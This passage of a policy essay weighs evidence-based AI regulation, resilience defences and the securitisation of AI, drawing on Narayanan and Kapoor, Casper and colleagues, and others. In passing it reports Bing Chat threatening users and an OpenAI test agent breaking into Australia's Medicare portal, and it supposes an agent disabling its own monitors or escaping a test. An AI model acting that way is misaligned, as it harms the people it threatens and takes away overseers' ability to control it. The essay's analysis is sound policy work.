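Testing the claim about institutions would require an agency's budget, staff time and enforcement record from before and after it took up frontier risk, and governments rarely publish that much. The cases that can be checked don't show an obvious trade-off. California passed SB 53 in the same year as about a dozen other AI laws, and AISI dropped bias from its focus while adding work on child abuse imagery. But nobody knows what the same legislators and scientists would have done with their time if runaway AI had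 not been a concern.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could make other existential risks worse, so reducing those effects would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Campaigners have a more tactical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Campaigners who mainly fear catastrophe might therefore do well to start with chatbots and jobs. But governments may respond to voters' demands by acting on those issues and doing nothing about frontier models.

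### Should governments wait for demonstrated harm?

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and the American testing centre's mandate puts "demonstrable risks" first. This preference makes sense because officials who restrict a technology on a guess may forbid something useful, and the rule can easily remain in force after the guess has been abandoned. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish the "marginal" risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

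In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases from which to estimate the risk, as car insurers do, nor known rules from which to calculate it, as poker players do. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is why the forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

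The demand for evidence can also count against work on specific harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, argued against rules on AI discrimination by saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of a problem.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. It arises partly because scientists don't understand AI systems well enough and partly because companies hold information that governments lack. More research should help with the first problem, but the second could continue indefinitely unless companies choose to share what they know or are required to.

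*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof can prevent a government from ever getting the proof. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could end up in court. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

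Their solution is to treat two kinds of rules differently. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. "Process" rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, document tests or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence about risks in general. By their count, in February 2025 Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine.

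Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but in both cases the people raising the alarm turned out to be right. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan offer a counterexample. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Officials can't know in advance whether a new technology will turn out more like tobacco or more like encryption.

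### When waiting is cheaper

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A government is considering a licensing rule for frontier models that would cost the economy $10 billion and be hard to repeal. Its advisers think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, then without the rule there is a 5% chance of a disaster in the next two years that would cause $500 billion in damage. The rule would prevent it. Two years of research would show whether the danger is real, and the government could then adopt the rule only if needed.

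Acting now costs $10 billion in any case. The expected cost of waiting is:

chance the danger is real × (cost of the rule + chance of disaster while waiting × damage)

0.1 × ($10 billion + 0.05 × $500 billion) = $3.5 billion

Waiting is the better choice in this case because the government will probably find that it never needed the rule. Whether to wait depends on the size of the disaster and the advisers' estimate of the probability that the danger is real.

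| Damage from a disaster | Chance that the danger is real | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $3.5 billion | Wait |
| $5 trillion | 10% | $10 billion | $26 billion | Act |
| $5 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $2.6 billion | Wait |

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here because, with $5 trillion at stake, an adviser who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 1% would give opposite advice, and neither could prove the other wrong. The method also fails for human extinction if anyone counts that loss as infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense.

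Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence arrives. If the companies don't share their records, the government in the first row may know no more after two years than it does today. If it then adopted the rule anyway, the rule would still cost $10 billion, and the delay would add an expected $2.5 billion in damage. If a reporting duty that cost $100 million produced the missing evidence, the expected total would be $3.6 billion.

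*Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the institutions for governing very powerful AI, so they must start before the capabilities arrive. If the government in the example needed three more years after the research to set up a licensing office, the chance of a disaster before the rule took effect would rise from 5% to about 12%, and the expected cost of waiting would double to about $7 billion. Waiting would still be cheaper than licensing now, but by much less, and starting to hire early would be cheaper still.

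The two camps are closer on reporting than their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules, reports of harmful events, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The serious disagreement is about licences, bans and other measures that are costly or hard to undo.

### Do ordinary defences also protect against loss of control?

If the defences that stop criminals also stop runaway AI, a ministry can invest in them without deciding who is right about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail for this approach, which they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

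One argument about misuse favours defences outside the model. A criminal who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise her social media posts and then write her a friendly email. A marketing firm could reasonably make both requests, so a model that refused them would frustrate honest customers, and the criminal could go elsewhere. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

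Computer security offers a useful precedent. Long before language models, programmers had free tools that could find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders knew their own systems better and benefited more. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such transitions were painful and that teenagers could once take down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

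They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. The Oakland jobs programme ran into the same problem.

They also claim, more contentiously, that these defences protect against misaligned AI. They are at least partly right, because a patched server keeps out a misaligned agent as well as a human intruder. But they note that misalignment involves no malicious user. Arrests, account bans and the threat of prison work only when there is one, so they would not have stopped the hypothetical database-cleaning agent.

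Defences at the target also do not protect the developer's own computers. If an agent inside an AI company disables the systems that monitor it, even excellent security at a hospital offers very little protection, at least until the agent reaches the hospital.

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to catch bad behaviour early. They imagined a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, and wrote that this would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, which shows that a developer can miss the early failures it is supposed to learn from. The case doesn't refute their view that organisations will trust only systems that have proved reliable, because the agent was in a test and had no important job. The agent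 also got in through a flaw in an outdated portal, which ordinary maintenance might well have fixed.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. But it accepts that some of the essay's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more urgent. People who disagree about what AI will become can therefore still support some of the same measures, such as repairing servers.

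| Measure | Against people who misuse AI | Against AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Helps | Helps outside the developer's own systems |
| Incident reports from AI developers | Help | Help, especially if they include near misses |
| Screening of DNA orders and dangerous materials | Helps | Helps if the system needs a supplier |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
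| Customer identity checks and account bans | Help | Do very little |
| Criminal penalties for users | Help | Do very little |
| Tests for deception and self-replication | Do very little | Help |
| Containment and monitoring of agents in training | Do very little | Help |
| Open release of powerful models | Arms attackers and defenders | May make control harder |

The two aims conflict most clearly over open release. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support it because it gives more defenders access to good tools and helps prevent power from concentrating in a few companies. They acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control and say governments should be ready to change course. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would make them easier to supervise, but if hospitals and banks all relied on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all.

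Resilience also does not fully address specific harms. A better email filter does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic intervention does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses and concentrated power are far more important than catastrophes.

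### What changes when AI becomes a security matter

Political scientists use securitisation theory to study how an ordinary political issue becomes a security matter. A leader or expert tells an audience that something it values, usually the nation, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures the audience would normally reject. If the audience agrees, the issue has been securitised. The theory is about persuasion, so it applies whether the threat is real, exaggerated or invented.

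*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied securitization theory to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. The researchers found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. In a threat-based approach, officials name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. In a risk-based approach, they look for conditions that could lead to harm and manage them over time, mostly through regulation and safety margins.

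Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages in 25 texts by topic. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, 10.7% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 order, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. But a national security commission was always likely to write about armies and rivals, and a sample of 25 texts can't separate the effect of an author's job from that of the politics of the day. The researchers call the evidence for a difference between the Trump and Biden administrations inconclusive.

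Treating AI as a security matter has practical advantages. A state already has security agencies, with staff and money, and can use them long before it could negotiate a treaty. Other countries may also benefit. If a government fears a biological attack at home and makes its developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, it also protects its neighbours. Rules that stop China from stealing an American model would also keep the model from terrorists. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the convention that banned such weapons.

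Rivalry between governments is the main danger. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Governments that think they are in a race have a reason to take less care and to distrust any agreement that would slow them down. In the worst case Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, a country that feared a rival's breakthrough might attack the rival's data centres. Emergency powers can also spread. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would need ever tighter control over what companies and researchers may publish, because other developers can match a restricted model within months.

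Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether any of this is working, as with Australia's unpublished review of the Medicare break-in.

Some harms hardly fit a security approach. If a welfare office wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, no foreign enemy is involved. Bareis and colleagues mention the policing of vulnerable groups as a present harm. In that case the state itself uses the AI, and its security agencies are poorly placed to protect people from it. Courts, equality bodies and data protection regulators can protect them, but they gain very little when new money goes to intelligence and defence.

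Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk-based approach and want governments to handle AI through ordinary policy where they can. They point out that Biden's requirement for companies to report training runs and test results would be standard practice in aviation or pharmaceuticals. But Biden had to use a Cold War defence law to impose it, because Congress had passed no ordinary law that would let him.

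The risk-based approach also works better for loss of control, because no adversary is behind an AI agent that escapes from an American company's test. Security agencies can take this approach too, as the National Security Agency did when it helped write the October 2026 advice on agents that undermine human oversight.
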